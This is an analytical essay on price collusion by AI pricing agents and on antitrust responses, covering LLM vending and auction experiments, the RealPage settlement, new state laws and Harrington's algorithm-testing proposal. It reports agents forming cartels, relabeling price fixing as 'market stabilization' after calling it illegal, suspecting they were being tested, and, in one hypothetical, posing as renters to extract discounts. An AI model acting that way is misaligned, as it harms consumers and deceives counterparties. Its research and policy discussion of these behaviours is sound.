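Andon appears not to have run the arena with a ban on collusion. The results therefore show what the models do by default when asked to make money and given their rivals' addresses, but not whether they would obey a ban, which is what a firm writing an instruction needs to know.

Some of the agents' reasoning suggests that a ban would help. In Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the model considered whether anyone might report it for collusion, concluded that "Price coordination via messaging is allowed in this sim", and raised its main drink prices by about 34 per cent. On another occasion it rejected a scheme as "probably against the rules". It seems to have looked for a rule and guessed when it found none. TechRepublic cites a different test, the Manager Coercion Benchmark, in which a plain instruction not to coerce reduced the worst behaviour of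 every model tested.

Fable 5 gives more reason for doubt. It wrote that price fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", which is about as clear a prohibition as an owner could have written. Later in the same run, it considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". An owner's prohibition would presumably be open to the same kind of relabeling.

Running the arena with and without one added sentence would settle this. Andon puts the model fees for a solo year with Opus 5.5 at $476. At that rate, twelve runs of each version would cost about $11,400 per agent, but the arena would probably cost more because agents have more emails to read there.

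Even then, the agents might behave differently because they know the customers are imaginary. Several of these models wrote that they were in a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) relays Andon's finding that a later model, Claude Fable 5.2, recalled details from the paper describing the test and suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trick. Recognizing the simulation could bias the results either way. A model may collude because nobody gets hurt, or refuse because it thinks an examiner is watching. Management's canned reply that it might or might not act on a report also gave agents little reason to fear being caught.

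### Auctions with a chat channel

Language models have colluded in auctions as well as when running vending machines. Mazur's *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* tested them in eight-round auctions with an optional message channel. Every model tested used the channel to form cartels, negotiating price floors and then enforcing them, although no prompt suggested it. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes auctions of the same kind, in which the instruction was to "maximize cumulative profit across the whole trading session". It quotes a seller proposing that all sellers ask for 63, the highest price any buyer had bid, with "No undercutting".

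The design may have pushed the agents slightly toward discussing prices. Competing sellers in an auction have almost nothing legitimate to tell each other, so an agent that tries to work out what the channel is for will soon think of prices. The arena's agents had another reason to communicate, because they had goods to trade.

Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, varied the conditions under which LLM agents sold in a double auction, where buyers post the most they will pay and sellers post the least they will accept. The sellers colluded more when they could talk to each other, some models colluded more readily than others, and pressure from authority figures also affected their behavior. They define collusion as secretive cooperation that harms another party. That is narrower than American law, which also condemns open agreements on price.

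The agents in earlier experiments kept prices high without exchanging messages, so a ban on messages can remove only part of the problem. Neves and Bussmann (2026), in *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs*, found that prices in a two-seller market settled above the competitive level without any instruction to collude, and that communication strengthened this behaviour. The results also differed between English and Portuguese, so a firm that tests its instruction in one language should probably test it again in the other.

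### Whose agreement it is

Asil and Wollmann (2023), in *Can Machines Commit Crimes Under US Antitrust Laws?*, consider a case in which a firm's language model writes to a competitor's pricing manager to propose collusion, the manager agrees, and the model raises the price. They argue, from the observed behaviour of the most widely used model of the time, that this was about to happen in practice. In their view, the exchange meets the Sherman Act's requirements of agreement and intent, and could make both firms and the competitor's manager criminally liable.

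The manager is the easiest of the three to convict because he or she knowingly accepted an offer to fix prices. The argument is open to attack because the list includes no one at the firm that used the model. If a program cannot be a party to an agreement, and no employee of that firm knew about the email, it is fair to ask whom the manager agreed with.

MTLR's *Act 2 Enforcement for Antitrust and Algorithms* (2018) argued that enforcers should look to Section 2 of the Sherman Act because it was so unclear whether algorithms make agreements, and between whom. Section 2 can apply to a single firm, but few vending businesses have the market power it requires. Appel (2024) traces a similar worry to Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, two law professors who described ways algorithms could raise prices without an agreement under the Act.

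These objections are much weaker against agents that send emails than against agents that silently match prices. A firm that gives software an email account and the power to set prices, and then keeps the profit, can hardly disown the messages. American companies are already liable for employees who disobey them. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld the company's Sherman Act conviction even though the purchasing agent responsible had disobeyed its instructions. Most American states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law under which two programs can form a contract even if no person knew of it. If an agent can commit its owner to buying 500 bottles of water, it is hard to see why it could not commit the owner to a minimum price for selling them.

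For a criminal conviction, however, the prosecutor must prove intent, and courts have always looked for a company's intent in the minds of its people. An agent's remark about the Sherman Act shows that the model had information about the law, but not that anyone at the firm knew what the agent was doing. The defence that nobody knew weakens quickly if, for example, an owner reads the agent's emails and leaves it running.

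The hardest case is the one in the arena, where agents stand on both sides and no human says yes to anything. Hovenkamp's view that liability turns on what the human participants agreed would seem to let both owners go. The American enforcement agencies are unlikely to accept that result. In a case about hotels in March 2024 they told a court that companies "cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust laws", a statement quoted by Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*

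### Offers that nobody accepts

When Fable 5 considered its pricing agreement, it reasoned that "the worst case is he ignores the proposal", which is wrong under American law.

An offer that the rival refuses is not an agreement, so it does not violate Section 1. In 1982 the head of American Airlines phoned the head of Braniff, a competitor in Dallas, and suggested that both airlines raise their fares by 20 per cent. Braniff's head recorded the call and gave the tape to the government. An appeals court held that the proposal could count as an attempt to monopolise under Section 2, but only because the two airlines together carried most of the airport's passengers. A refused offer between two small retailers would violate neither section.

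The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) closes this gap with Section 5 of the FTC Act, the ban on "unfair methods of competition" that it also used against Amazon. Since the early 1990s it has treated an invitation to collude as a violation in itself. It reasons that such an offer has no legitimate purpose, that an outsider can seldom tell whether the rival ignored it or quietly followed it, and that even a rival who never replies has learned what price the sender would like.

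The penalty is milder than for price fixing. The FTC normally obtains an order to stop, nobody goes to prison, and customers cannot sue under Section 5. The companies have also tended to settle, so the courts have hardly tested the theory. But for anyone instructing an agent, the timing matters more than the penalty, because the firm may be in violation as soon as the agent sends the email. A check that looks for replies, or for a later rise in prices, comes too late.

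### One rule and five messages

Suppose a vending company adds this sentence to its agent's prompt: "Never discuss prices, output or customers with a competitor." The table shows how the sentence, read literally, applies to five messages.

| Message | Under the rule | What the firm should want |
|---|---|---|
| "Let's all charge at least $2.15 for water." | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "We're only hurting each other. I'll ease off if you will." | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
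| "I can sell you 200 bottles of water at $1.30 each." | Forbidden | Allowed, with limits |
| "Water will cost $2.15 from Monday" (on a public website) | Unclear | Allowed |
| "No. I set my own prices. Don't write to me about this again." | Forbidden | Allowed |

The rule works on the price-floor message. The agent can recognise that message without knowing any economics, and a reviewer can find it by searching the outbox. Many cartels start with a message this blunt, as Sol's did, so the rule is worth having for that message alone.

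The ban doesn't cover the truce, because the truce mentions no price, quantity or customer. Yet to both agents, "ease off" means charging more. Opus 5's idea of splitting products raises the same difficulty, since "You take drinks and I'll take snacks" divides a market without using any of the three forbidden topics. The company could add products, territories and opening hours to the list, but an agent looking for a profitable arrangement would still search the topics left off it. The company would do better to forbid any understanding about how hard either side will compete.

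Competitors often supply each other, as the wood pulp producers did, and an agent that sells to a competitor has to quote it a price. But the company cannot exempt all wholesale dealings. Fable 5 planned to make a rival a dependent customer so that it could dictate the rival's prices, and TechFeed reports that Opus 5 offered bulk discounts to rivals that followed its retail prices. An exception for wholesale should let the agent quote the price a rival pays, but not attach conditions to the prices that rival charges.

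Even a quote with no conditions can raise prices. In the market with two firms and a unit cost of $1, one firm might become the other's only supplier, at $1.30 a unit. The buyer would then have a higher cost to cover. The supplier would earn 30 cents whenever a customer went to its rival, so it would have less reason to compete for that customer. If each then picked its most profitable price for a single round, the supplier would charge about $1.69 and the buyer about $1.72, up from $1.47, without either mentioning retail prices. No rule about the content of messages would prevent this, so the company would have to limit how much its agent sells to competitors.

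A price on a public website is addressed to customers, but competitors read it too. If the agent treats publishing a price as discussing prices with a competitor, it cannot advertise. *Wood Pulp II* protects ordinary announcements of this kind, but the agent could create a risk by adding comments that don't help customers, such as the second half of "Water will cost $2.15 from Monday, and it will stay there unless somebody undercuts us." In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, one of two American publishers of newspaper coupon inserts, because its chief executive had explained on a conference call with investors the terms on which the company would end a price war. The FTC treated these public remarks as an invitation to collude.

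The most important exception to a rule against messaging competitors is for refusals. Since *Eturas*, a European firm that has read a rival's proposal may need to object to it, but an agent that obeys the rule strictly would say nothing. Letting the agent write the refusal itself is risky because it might also signal a price, for example by writing, "I can't agree to a floor, though I see no reason to go below $2.15." A fixed text written by a lawyer avoids that risk.

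A better instruction might read: "Do not propose, accept or hint at any understanding with a competitor about how either of you will compete. You may quote a price for goods you are selling to a competitor, but never mention what it charges its own customers. If a competitor suggests such an understanding, send the standard refusal and forward the message to the legal department." This handles the five messages better but is harder to check. A keyword search can roughly detect whether the agent has discussed prices, but deciding whether a message hints at an understanding requires judgement, and the agent making that judgement is the one with the profit target.

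Both versions also assume the agent knows who its competitors are. In the arena, the rivals wrote under human names. A real agent may hear from a wholesaler that runs a few machines of its own, or from a software supplier passing on what "other operators" plan to charge. It could answer either one freely without thinking it was writing to a competitor.

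## Rules about data: the RealPage settlement and the new state laws

Rival firms can learn each other's plans without communicating directly if they all send their records to the same software supplier. In August 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents, and later added six large property managers to the case. The lawsuit was about whether these companies had made illegal agreements, but the settlement with RealPage mostly regulates whose records the software may use, how old they must be, and how local its predictions may be. A program can follow rules like these without a definition of collusion.

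### How the software set rents

RealPage sold three pricing products: AI Revenue Management (AIRM), YieldStar and Lease Rent Options. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the official explanation of the settlement, describes the data they used. AIRM and YieldStar took signed leases, rental applications, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts from the software landlords used to run their buildings. Lease Rent Options relied on data that each landlord entered, which sometimes included competitors' confidential figures.

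AIRM produced a rent in two stages. RealPage first trained models on many landlords' records. One model estimated how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for an apartment, and two others estimated how likely a current tenant was to renew. When a landlord ran AIRM for a building, the software combined these estimates with the building's figures and with data from its competitors. The settlement calls these stages "model training" and "runtime operation" and has separate rules for each.

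According to the complaint, competitors' rents also determined a price range for each type of apartment, and the software would recommend rents above the top of that range but not below the bottom. Landlords could reject a recommendation. But the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that sent the department a critique of the settlement, notes that RealPage made rejecting one slow and encouraged landlords to accept recommendations automatically.

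Confidential data matters because listings leave out discounts. Suppose a building advertises an apartment at $2,000 a month and gives new tenants one month free. Over a 12-month lease, the tenant pays an average of $1,833 a month. A rival that reads the listing sees no price cut, but software with access to the signed lease can detect it that night. Secret discounts make high prices hard to sustain, and pooling lease data exposes those discounts. Forecasts also help keep prices high, because a landlord who knows that few leases across the street end in June can safely ask for more that month.

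The Justice Department alleged that the landlords and RealPage had agreed to share sensitive information and to use software that aligned their rents. Each landlord had a contract with RealPage. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, with the supplier as the hub and the contracts as the spokes. The hard part is usually proving the "rim", an agreement among the competitors themselves. The department cited user meetings where rival landlords discussed pricing, and a saying in the business that a rising tide raises all ships. RealPage denied wrongdoing, and the settlement did not decide whether there had been an agreement.

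### The judgment clause by clause

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The terms below come from the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment*, filed in November 2025. It gave RealPage 180 days to comply with most of them.

| Data about other owners' buildings | When the software sets a rent | When RealPage trains a model |
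|---|---|---|
| Public asking rents | Allowed | Allowed |
| Confidential data that is recent or from active leases | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | Forbidden |
| Confidential data at least 12 months old, from expired leases | Forbidden, with narrow exceptions | Allowed, within limits |
| Figures that a landlord typed in about a rival | Allowed for that landlord only | Forbidden |

The 12-month limit on the age of lease data follows the usual length of a lease. If a tenant signs a one-year lease on 1 March 2026, RealPage may train on it from March 2027. Only about 7 per cent of leases run longer than a year. As a shortcut for these, the judgment lets RealPage treat every lease in a database copy as expired once the copy is 16 months old. An 18-month lease that starts on 1 March 2026 and is copied that day becomes usable in July 2027, two months before it ends.

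The settlement lets the three existing models distinguish between states but not between cities or neighbourhoods. Any new model trained on confidential data from other owners must treat the whole country as one market. The department reasoned that states tend to be larger than local rental markets, so a statewide pattern reveals little about the building across the street. RealPage may use even old rents to train only the model that predicts whether a tenant will renew after seeing the new rent.

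**New buildings.** RealPage may use data from another owner's building to price a building without two years of its own history, but only if the newer building's owner has no comparable property and the other building is in a different urban area. RealPage may not use the same borrowed data for competing owners in the same area, or give them the same "synthetic curve", an estimate of supply or demand that it makes without any confidential data. The restriction on synthetic curves stops competitors from pricing with identical assumptions even when no confidential data is shared, so it regulates the pricing method as well as the data.

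Under the RealPage settlement, landlords may still let the software apply its recommendations automatically, but each must set its own limits on increases and decreases. The software must also allow rents to fall below the price range by as much as they can rise above it. If the range is $1,800 to $2,200 and a landlord permits rents 5 per cent above the top, or $2,310, the software must also allow rents 5 per cent below the bottom, or $1,710. RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting recommendations or make rejecting them difficult. When a type of apartment reaches its target occupancy, the software may use only that building's own information to raise the recommended rent, which rules out even competitors' public prices.

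The Justice Department chooses a monitor with the court's approval, and RealPage pays the monitor. For three years, which the department can extend by 18 months, the monitor may inspect code, interview employees and examine how RealPage trains its models. RealPage's general counsel must certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury. The judgment lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four.

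A monitor can check most of these rules by looking up who owns a record, when it dates from and where it went.

### Ways around the data rules

The American Antitrust Institute's most practical objection is that landlords can enter each other's figures into the software. If four landlords in a town swap lease forecasts and each enters the other three's forecasts, the software has much the same local information as before the settlement. The institute is wrong that RealPage may also train its models on these figures, because the judgment expressly forbids it, but the software can still use them at runtime. The swap itself might be illegal, but the monitor oversees RealPage and may never learn of it.

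The institute also worries that an ambiguous definition could let RealPage go on using its customers' data to advise their competitors. On one reading, the judgment protects only the confidential data of landlords who don't use RealPage's pricing software. That reading seems unlikely to succeed in court. The judgment requires courts to interpret it in light of its aim of restoring competition, and they can enforce a provision that is specific and reasonably detailed even if its wording is unclear.

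Common pricing rules are a bigger problem because they need no confidential data. The institute imagines RealPage recommending a 20 per cent increase to every landlord in a market, and each landlord adopting a 10 per cent increase because it expects its rivals to have received similar advice. The judgment puts no cap on recommendations. In the two-firm market, if both firms raise the competitive price of $1.47 by 10 per cent, to $1.62, each earns 27.9 a round instead of 22.3. A firm that then undercut the other would gain only another 0.7 in that round, so a modest shared increase needs very little enforcement.

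### California and New York

California's legislature took a different approach in AB 325, which applies to every industry and has been in force since January 2026. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard, Creates Uncertainty on Coercive Uses* (2025) reports that the bill was initially meant to ban pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' nonpublic data, but legislators dropped that ban. The final law forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. A plaintiff suing under that clause must still prove an agreement.

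In BillTrack50's (2025) summary, the law defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology that several parties use and that draws on competitor data to influence prices or commercial terms. This could cover a spreadsheet as well as a language model. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft went further by covering any process that used "the same or substantially similar data" to perform a similar function. Two shops that separately built agents to read the same public prices might have met that definition. The final law does not affect a firm's own proprietary tool, according to Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*.

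AB 325 also forbids anyone who uses or distributes a common pricing algorithm from coercing another person into adopting the price it recommends. This clause doesn't mention a conspiracy, so a supplier that pressured a single customer might violate it. How much pressure amounts to coercion is uncertain.

The most important change in practice may be that plaintiffs suing under California's antitrust law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith sum up the law in *AB 325 and SB 763* as the same prohibited conduct with a lower pleading standard. A case like the one over text messages could reach discovery more easily, but the plaintiffs would still lose if the evidence fitted tacit collusion as well as it fitted an agreement.

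New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents. It applies to software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning that it collects rents, supply levels or lease dates from two or more landlords, processes them by computer (including to train an algorithm), and recommends rents or other lease terms. A landlord may not knowingly or recklessly set rents based on such a recommendation. Tenants don't have to prove that landlords talked to each other, because the law treats following the software's recommendations as a form of collusion.

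New York's law also makes no exception for public or old data. RealPage sued to block the law in November 2025, arguing that it restricts speech and would forbid even advice based only on public information. The law closes the gap that common pricing rules leave in the federal settlement, but only for software that collects data from several landlords.

### When rivals buy the same software

Outside New York's rental market, competitors can usually buy the same pricing software as long as it keeps their confidential data apart. The leading case is *Gibson v. Cendyn*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in August 2025. Hotel guests had sued the software company Cendyn and several Las Vegas Strip hotel operators that licensed its pricing products. By the time of the appeal, the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels conspired with one another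 and argued instead that the separate licences together restrained competition.

The court disagreed. Each hotel had bought pricing software and remained free to ignore its advice. The guests did not claim that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another. Competitors often buy the same tools from the same supplier, and the court held that doing so does not by itself restrain trade. The decision leaves room for a case with evidence that the hotels had agreed to follow the software's advice, or that the software had pooled their confidential information.

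A federal district court in New Jersey had reached a similar result in September 2024, in a case about Atlantic City casino hotels that used Cendyn's software. This was the hotel case in which the American enforcement agencies had warned that using an algorithm does not exempt companies from antitrust law. The judge dismissed the case anyway, partly because the plaintiffs did not allege that the hotels' confidential data was pooled. The plaintiffs appealed to the Third Circuit with the support of the American Antitrust Institute, which believes that shared pricing rules can be illegal even without shared data.

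The renters who sued RealPage did allege pooling, and in 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee let their main claims proceed. The court has now approved settlements with RealPage and landlords worth nearly $360 million, according to *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). Because these defendants settled, there will be no trial verdict in this case on whether they formed an illegal agreement, but other cases could still produce one. Several states say the Justice Department's settlement with RealPage does not end their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. The District of Columbia also has a separate suit, though a judge has cancelled its March 2027 trial date.

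### An agent that reads only public prices

The GPT-4 agents in Fish and colleagues' experiments saw only their own records and the price their rival had posted. The table shows how the new rules would apply to a firm that uses such an agent.

| Rule | What it targets | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage judgment | Competitors' confidential data and certain software features | Its data would be allowed |
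| AB 325 | A shared algorithm used in a conspiracy or with coercion | None without a conspiracy or coercion |
| New York's law | Rent software that collects and processes several landlords' data | None outside housing |
| *Gibson v. Cendyn* | Licences that restrain competition | Renting the same model as a rival is not enough |

These agents still charged well above the competitive price, yet a monitor with full access to their data would find nothing to report. Data rules fail to cover this case because the agents need only posted prices, not confidential data, to keep prices high.

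New York's law might apply if the agent worked for a landlord. An agent that read rivals' listings, analysed them and recommended a rent would perform all three parts of a coordinating function, unless a court decided that data collected "from" landlords must be supplied by the landlords themselves.

Banning the use of public prices would be hard to justify, because a shop needs to see its rivals' prices to try to beat them. A ban might also achieve little, because Keppo and colleagues found lower prices when only one of two agents could see its rival's past prices, and a general ban would hide those prices from both.

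A capable agent may also collect information that was previously impractical to gather. The RealPage judgment counts an asking rent or discount as public if a landlord would tell it to any "natural person" who plausibly came looking for an apartment. A language-model agent could email every leasing office in a city each night, pose as a renter and ask about free months of rent, which would uncover many discounts that used to be visible only in pooled lease data. The answers it receives may fall outside that part of the definition because the agent isn't a natural person, but the drafters were probably thinking of people who visit or phone.

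### Benchmarking and other harmless uses

Landlords have ordinary reasons to compare their buildings with others. An owner whose building is 12 per cent vacant will want to know the local average, because 4 per cent would suggest a problem with the building and 14 per cent a weak market. The RealPage judgment bars the company from showing one landlord another's confidential data inside a pricing product, "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age". Read literally, this covers even a ten-year-old average of 200 buildings, which could hardly help anyone coordinate rents today.

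RealPage may still sell separate benchmarking products and collect data through them. This preserves the harmless use of benchmarking, but a landlord might also look up a local figure in one of these products and use it to set its pricing software. Aggregating the data is not always a safeguard, because in a town with three landlords, an average of the other two reveals a lot.

The limits on training data could sometimes keep rents high. When demand falls in one city, a model trained only on year-old statewide data may be slow to recommend a cut. The American Antitrust Institute cites research by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim in which greater use of pricing algorithms was associated with faster rent cuts when predicted demand was low. The institute also suspects that RealPage accepted the limits because recent public data, such as Zillow's monthly local figures, can fill much of the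 gap. If so, the limits harm forecasts less, but they also do less to prevent coordination.

Two settlements with property managers in the same case make more specific exceptions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) for LivCor lets the company train its own supply and demand models on pooled data from different owners if the data excludes rents, discounts, occupancy and other pricing terms. A model could learn, for example, that more people look for apartments in summer. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge adds that data isn't confidential merely because it requires a paid subscription. This protects ordinary market research, but if only large landlords could afford a subscription, it might work much like a private data exchange among them.

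A firm could borrow from these definitions when instructing an agent: "Use our own records and prices that any customer could obtain. Never request or use a competitor's confidential figures, whoever supplies them." Unlike most prompt instructions, this one doesn't depend entirely on the agent following it, because the firm can withhold the forbidden data. But this works only to the extent that the firm knows where its data comes from.

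### What the model already knows

Language models complicate that last condition because their developers train them before property managers use them. The Willow Bridge judgment bars the company from using an outside pricing product whose model or algorithm was trained on other owners' confidential data, unless the product meets the terms of the RealPage judgment. Suppliers other than RealPage must certify that they comply. The judgment exempts general-purpose spreadsheets such as Excel but does not mention general-purpose language models. If a language model that recommends rents counts as a pricing product, its developer would have to certify compliance for an enormous body of training text.

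A rent schedule posted on a public website would probably count as public data. A harder case is a chatbot whose developer trains the next version on users' conversations. If landlords have pasted their lease records into those chats, the new model has learned from confidential data. A monitor can look up the owner and date of a database record and have the record deleted, but nobody can reliably do that with a fact that training has spread across billions of numerical settings. The model may also have kept nothing usable from the records, in which case a strict ban could exclude the model without protecting any renter.

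The law is also unsettled on suppliers whose models are shared by rivals. If ten competing shops rent the same model and the supplier keeps their records apart, *Gibson* suggests that the arrangement is lawful. But suppose the supplier retrains the model on whatever earned its customers the most profit. No shop would see another's figures, but each would use a pricing method shaped by all ten, and that method might include not undercutting rivals' high prices. AB 325's definition could plausibly cover such a model, but the shops would break the law's main prohibition only if they had conspired.

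RealPage's duty not to give competing landlords the same synthetic curve is the nearest precedent for a rule that could prevent competitors from renting the same language model. RealPage can comply by drawing another curve. But only a few companies make the best language models, so under such a rule many firms would have to use a worse one, even if they had never used a better one to raise a price.

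## Harrington's proposal to outlaw certain pricing strategies

An agent can follow every rule about messages and data and still respond to each of its rival's price cuts by cutting its own price. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed in 2018 to prohibit that strategy, regardless of what the agent has read or whether it has communicated with anyone.

### From managers' minds to program code

Harrington's (2019) *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* opens with an example of two online booksellers. Each manager separately installs a program that experiments with prices and keeps whatever earns more. Neither manager understands the program or knows that the other has one. Some months later, prices and profits are up, and the managers are happy to leave the programs running.

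Harrington thinks neither bookseller has violated Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The programs used only ordinary market data, and the managers had no understanding with each other because neither foresaw the result. A company might be liable for its software as it is for its employees, but only if the software itself could take part in a meeting of minds. Harrington doubts this, citing the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese Room" thought experiment, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions convincingly by following a rule book. Programs that coordinate prices may understand just as little. Even a program that did understand would also have to attribute a mind to its rival, and Harrington doubts a court would accept that a program could do so.

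Language models make this part of the argument harder to defend, since an agent that writes "the competitor will probably hold" has at least produced the sentence that a person with such an understanding would write. The conclusion is probably still right, because even the human managers of the four American phone carriers were not liable merely for expecting rivals to follow a price increase.

Some lawyers answer that programmers can simply write pricing programs to comply with the Sherman Act. Harrington replies that this would only stop the programs from sending each other messages.

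Harrington divides the process into three stages: firms communicate, they adopt collusive strategies, and prices rise. American law prohibits only the communication, but he defines collusion as the second stage, in which firms use strategies that reward a rival for keeping prices high and punish it for cutting them. High prices alone are not collusion, since a government price floor would also produce them.

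Courts concentrate on communication because they cannot directly observe a person's pricing strategy. If a petrol station raises its price and the station opposite follows, the second may have accepted an invitation to collude, or the wholesale price may have risen for both. A court that used only prices to tell these cases apart would often be wrong, and firms that could not predict its decisions would have little reason to change their behaviour.

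A program's strategy is easier to examine than a person's, so Harrington proposes to outlaw certain pricing algorithms that support prices above the competitive level, without requiring a prosecutor to prove an agreement. An investigator could read the code, which Harrington calls static testing, or feed the program data and record the prices it sets, which he calls dynamic testing. He expected static testing to fail for neural networks, the kind of system that underlies language models, so investigators would have to rely almost entirely on dynamic testing for a language-model agent.

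### Finding the properties to prohibit

Harrington illustrates the ban with a market in which two firms can each charge a low price or a high one. Each earns 2 if both charge the low price and 4 if both charge the high one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. A firm earns more by charging the low price against any rival that ignores what the firm does. High prices can last only if each firm's pricing program responds to what its rival charged before, and Harrington would ban that response in this market. The programs could still charge either price, but they could not threaten to charge the low one if a rival did.

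(With these numbers the threat must last more than one round. A firm that cuts its price gains 2 at once, and a single round of low prices costs it 2 later, a bargain for anyone who prefers money sooner.)

Harrington says the same ban would be wrong in a real market, where firms have ordinary reasons to look at rivals' prices. He proposes finding a better ban by experiment. Researchers would run many learning programs in simulated markets and record which runs end in competitive prices and which in high ones. They would then test the programs for properties that appear only when prices are high. Finally, they would rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden and check that the ban makes high prices rarer without distorting competitive ones.

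To compare candidate prohibitions, he uses a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{\Pr(\text{prohibited}\mid\text{collusive})}{\Pr(\text{prohibited}\mid\text{competitive})}$$

The numerator is the chance that the test condemns a collusive algorithm, and the denominator is the chance that it condemns a competitive one. Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of collusive algorithms and wrongly condemns 5 per cent of competitive ones, for a ratio of 16. If 50 firms in 1,000 use a collusive algorithm, the test condemns 40 of them along with about 48 of the other 950. More than half of the condemned firms would be innocent, despite the impressive ratio. (These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real share of collusive algorithms.)

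Harrington is hopeful about the ratio because he thinks the features that make pricing software useful differ from those that sustain collusion. Good software estimates demand, responds quickly to changes in costs and stock levels, and sometimes charges different customers different prices. The price experiments that help a program estimate demand should disrupt coordination, and personalised prices are hard for rivals to monitor.

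### Two invented price histories

Agents like Garra's are convenient to test because almost everything they know about the market is in the prompt. In the two-firm market, an auditor could write two prompts with the same instructions, unit cost ($1) and first 99 rounds, in which both firms charged $1.93. In round 100, the rival charges $1.93 again in the steady history but $1.66 in the price-cut history. For the price-cut history, the auditor must also lower the agent's own sales in that round from 36.5 to 21.7 to keep the record consistent. Because a language model's answers vary, the auditor should run each prompt several times before comparing the agent's next prices.

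| Agent's strategy | Next price, steady history | Next price, price-cut history |
|---|---|---|
| Give the best reply | $1.66 | $1.55 |
| Punish a cut with the competitive price | $1.93 | $1.47 |
| Match the rival's last price | $1.93 | $1.66 |
| Ignore the rival | $1.93 | $1.93 |

A best reply is the price that earns the most in one round if the rival's price stays where it is. An agent that always gives the best reply isn't punishing anyone, yet it charges 11 cents less in the price-cut history, so a lower price after a cut doesn't by itself prove punishment. How far the price falls is more informative, but the differences are small. If the rival stays at $1.66, the agent earns 30.5 at its best reply of $1.55 and 29.7 at $1.47. An agent that expected its rival to keep cutting might also choose $1.47.

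The steady history gives stronger evidence. With its rival at $1.93, the agent could earn 41.2 by undercutting but earns only 33.7 by holding its price. If it gives up that extra profit while its rival's price is high, then prices below its best reply when the rival cuts, that behavior is hard to explain unless the agent is rewarding high prices and punishing low ones. The auditor needs to see both behaviors, because an agent that ignores its rival would also give up the profit from undercutting but would not punish a price cut.

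Ordinary price matching produces almost the same pattern. A shop that promises to match any competitor's price keeps its own price high while its rival does and cuts when the rival cuts. If the rival expects the shop to match a cut from $1.93 to $1.66 one round later and permanently, the cut loses money for any rival that values a dollar of profit in the next round at more than about 63 cents in this one. The shop's promise deters price cuts whether or not the owner wants it to. A ban on every strategy with that effect would cover some very common software, because matching the lowest competitor is a standard option in the pricing tools that online marketplaces offer their sellers.

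The petrol-station problem can also arise here, because an agent may treat its rival's price cut as a sign that wholesale prices have fallen. Unlike a court, the auditor can state in both prompts that the agent's cost is unchanged, then run another pair in which the agent's cost falls and the rival's price does not. An agent that responds to costs will lower its price in that pair, while one that only copies its rival will not.

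Tran and Yu came close to running this test when they forced price cuts. GPT-5.2 matched the cuts, so it would probably have failed, even though it seldom reached cartel-like prices.

### A moving target

Harrington anticipates two difficulties with dynamic testing. An auditor cannot try every possible input, and a program that keeps learning may no longer use the strategy that set the earlier suspicious prices. To the first, he answers that an auditor testing how the program reacts to rivals needs to vary only the rivals' prices, over a representative sample of costs and demand. To the second, he answers that the program may keep the relevant property even as it changes in other ways.

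That answer is less convincing for language models. In Fish and colleagues' experiments, changing a few sentences in the prompt was associated with a much weaker response to a rival's price cut. A firm would therefore have to test the exact combination of model, prompt and notes it uses, and test again after every change. Testing is cheap enough for a firm checking its own agent. It would be harder for a prosecutor looking back two years, because the firm may have overwritten the prompt and the developer may have withdrawn the model. A workable ban would probably have to require firms to keep old prompts and notes, and give investigators some way to run old models.

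The auditor also has to invent notes that fit the history. If an agent finds a plan in its notes that it would never have written, it may behave strangely, or suspect a test, as several models did in the vending-machine simulations.

### Rivals' prices as ordinary information

In *Limiting Algorithmic Coordination*, the law professor Gal (2023) reviews this family of proposals, including a version by Calvano and colleagues in which a regulator would approve each algorithm before use. Gal sees advantages in targeting the conduct that keeps prices high, but finds three problems. First, decades of court decisions allow firms to anticipate each other's prices. Second, regulators would struggle to choose the market in which to test a program, including how many rivals it should have, how similar their products should be, and what software they should run. Third, a program that is harmless against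 one rival may collude with another, so a regulator might have to test it again whenever the market changed.

Gal considers the remedy the most fundamental problem, because firms react to rivals in competitive markets too. A competitor's price may reflect better information about demand. A firm deciding whether to invest in a better product needs to know how much more than its rivals it could charge. Calvano and colleagues compare removing collusion from an algorithm with removing racial or gender bias, but Gal rejects the analogy because a lender can make a good decision without considering an applicant's race, whereas a seller that disregards rivals' prices lacks some of the information it needs. If the law let an algorithm give rivals' prices some weight, it would have to specify how much, and Gal finds no economic theory for determining the amount.

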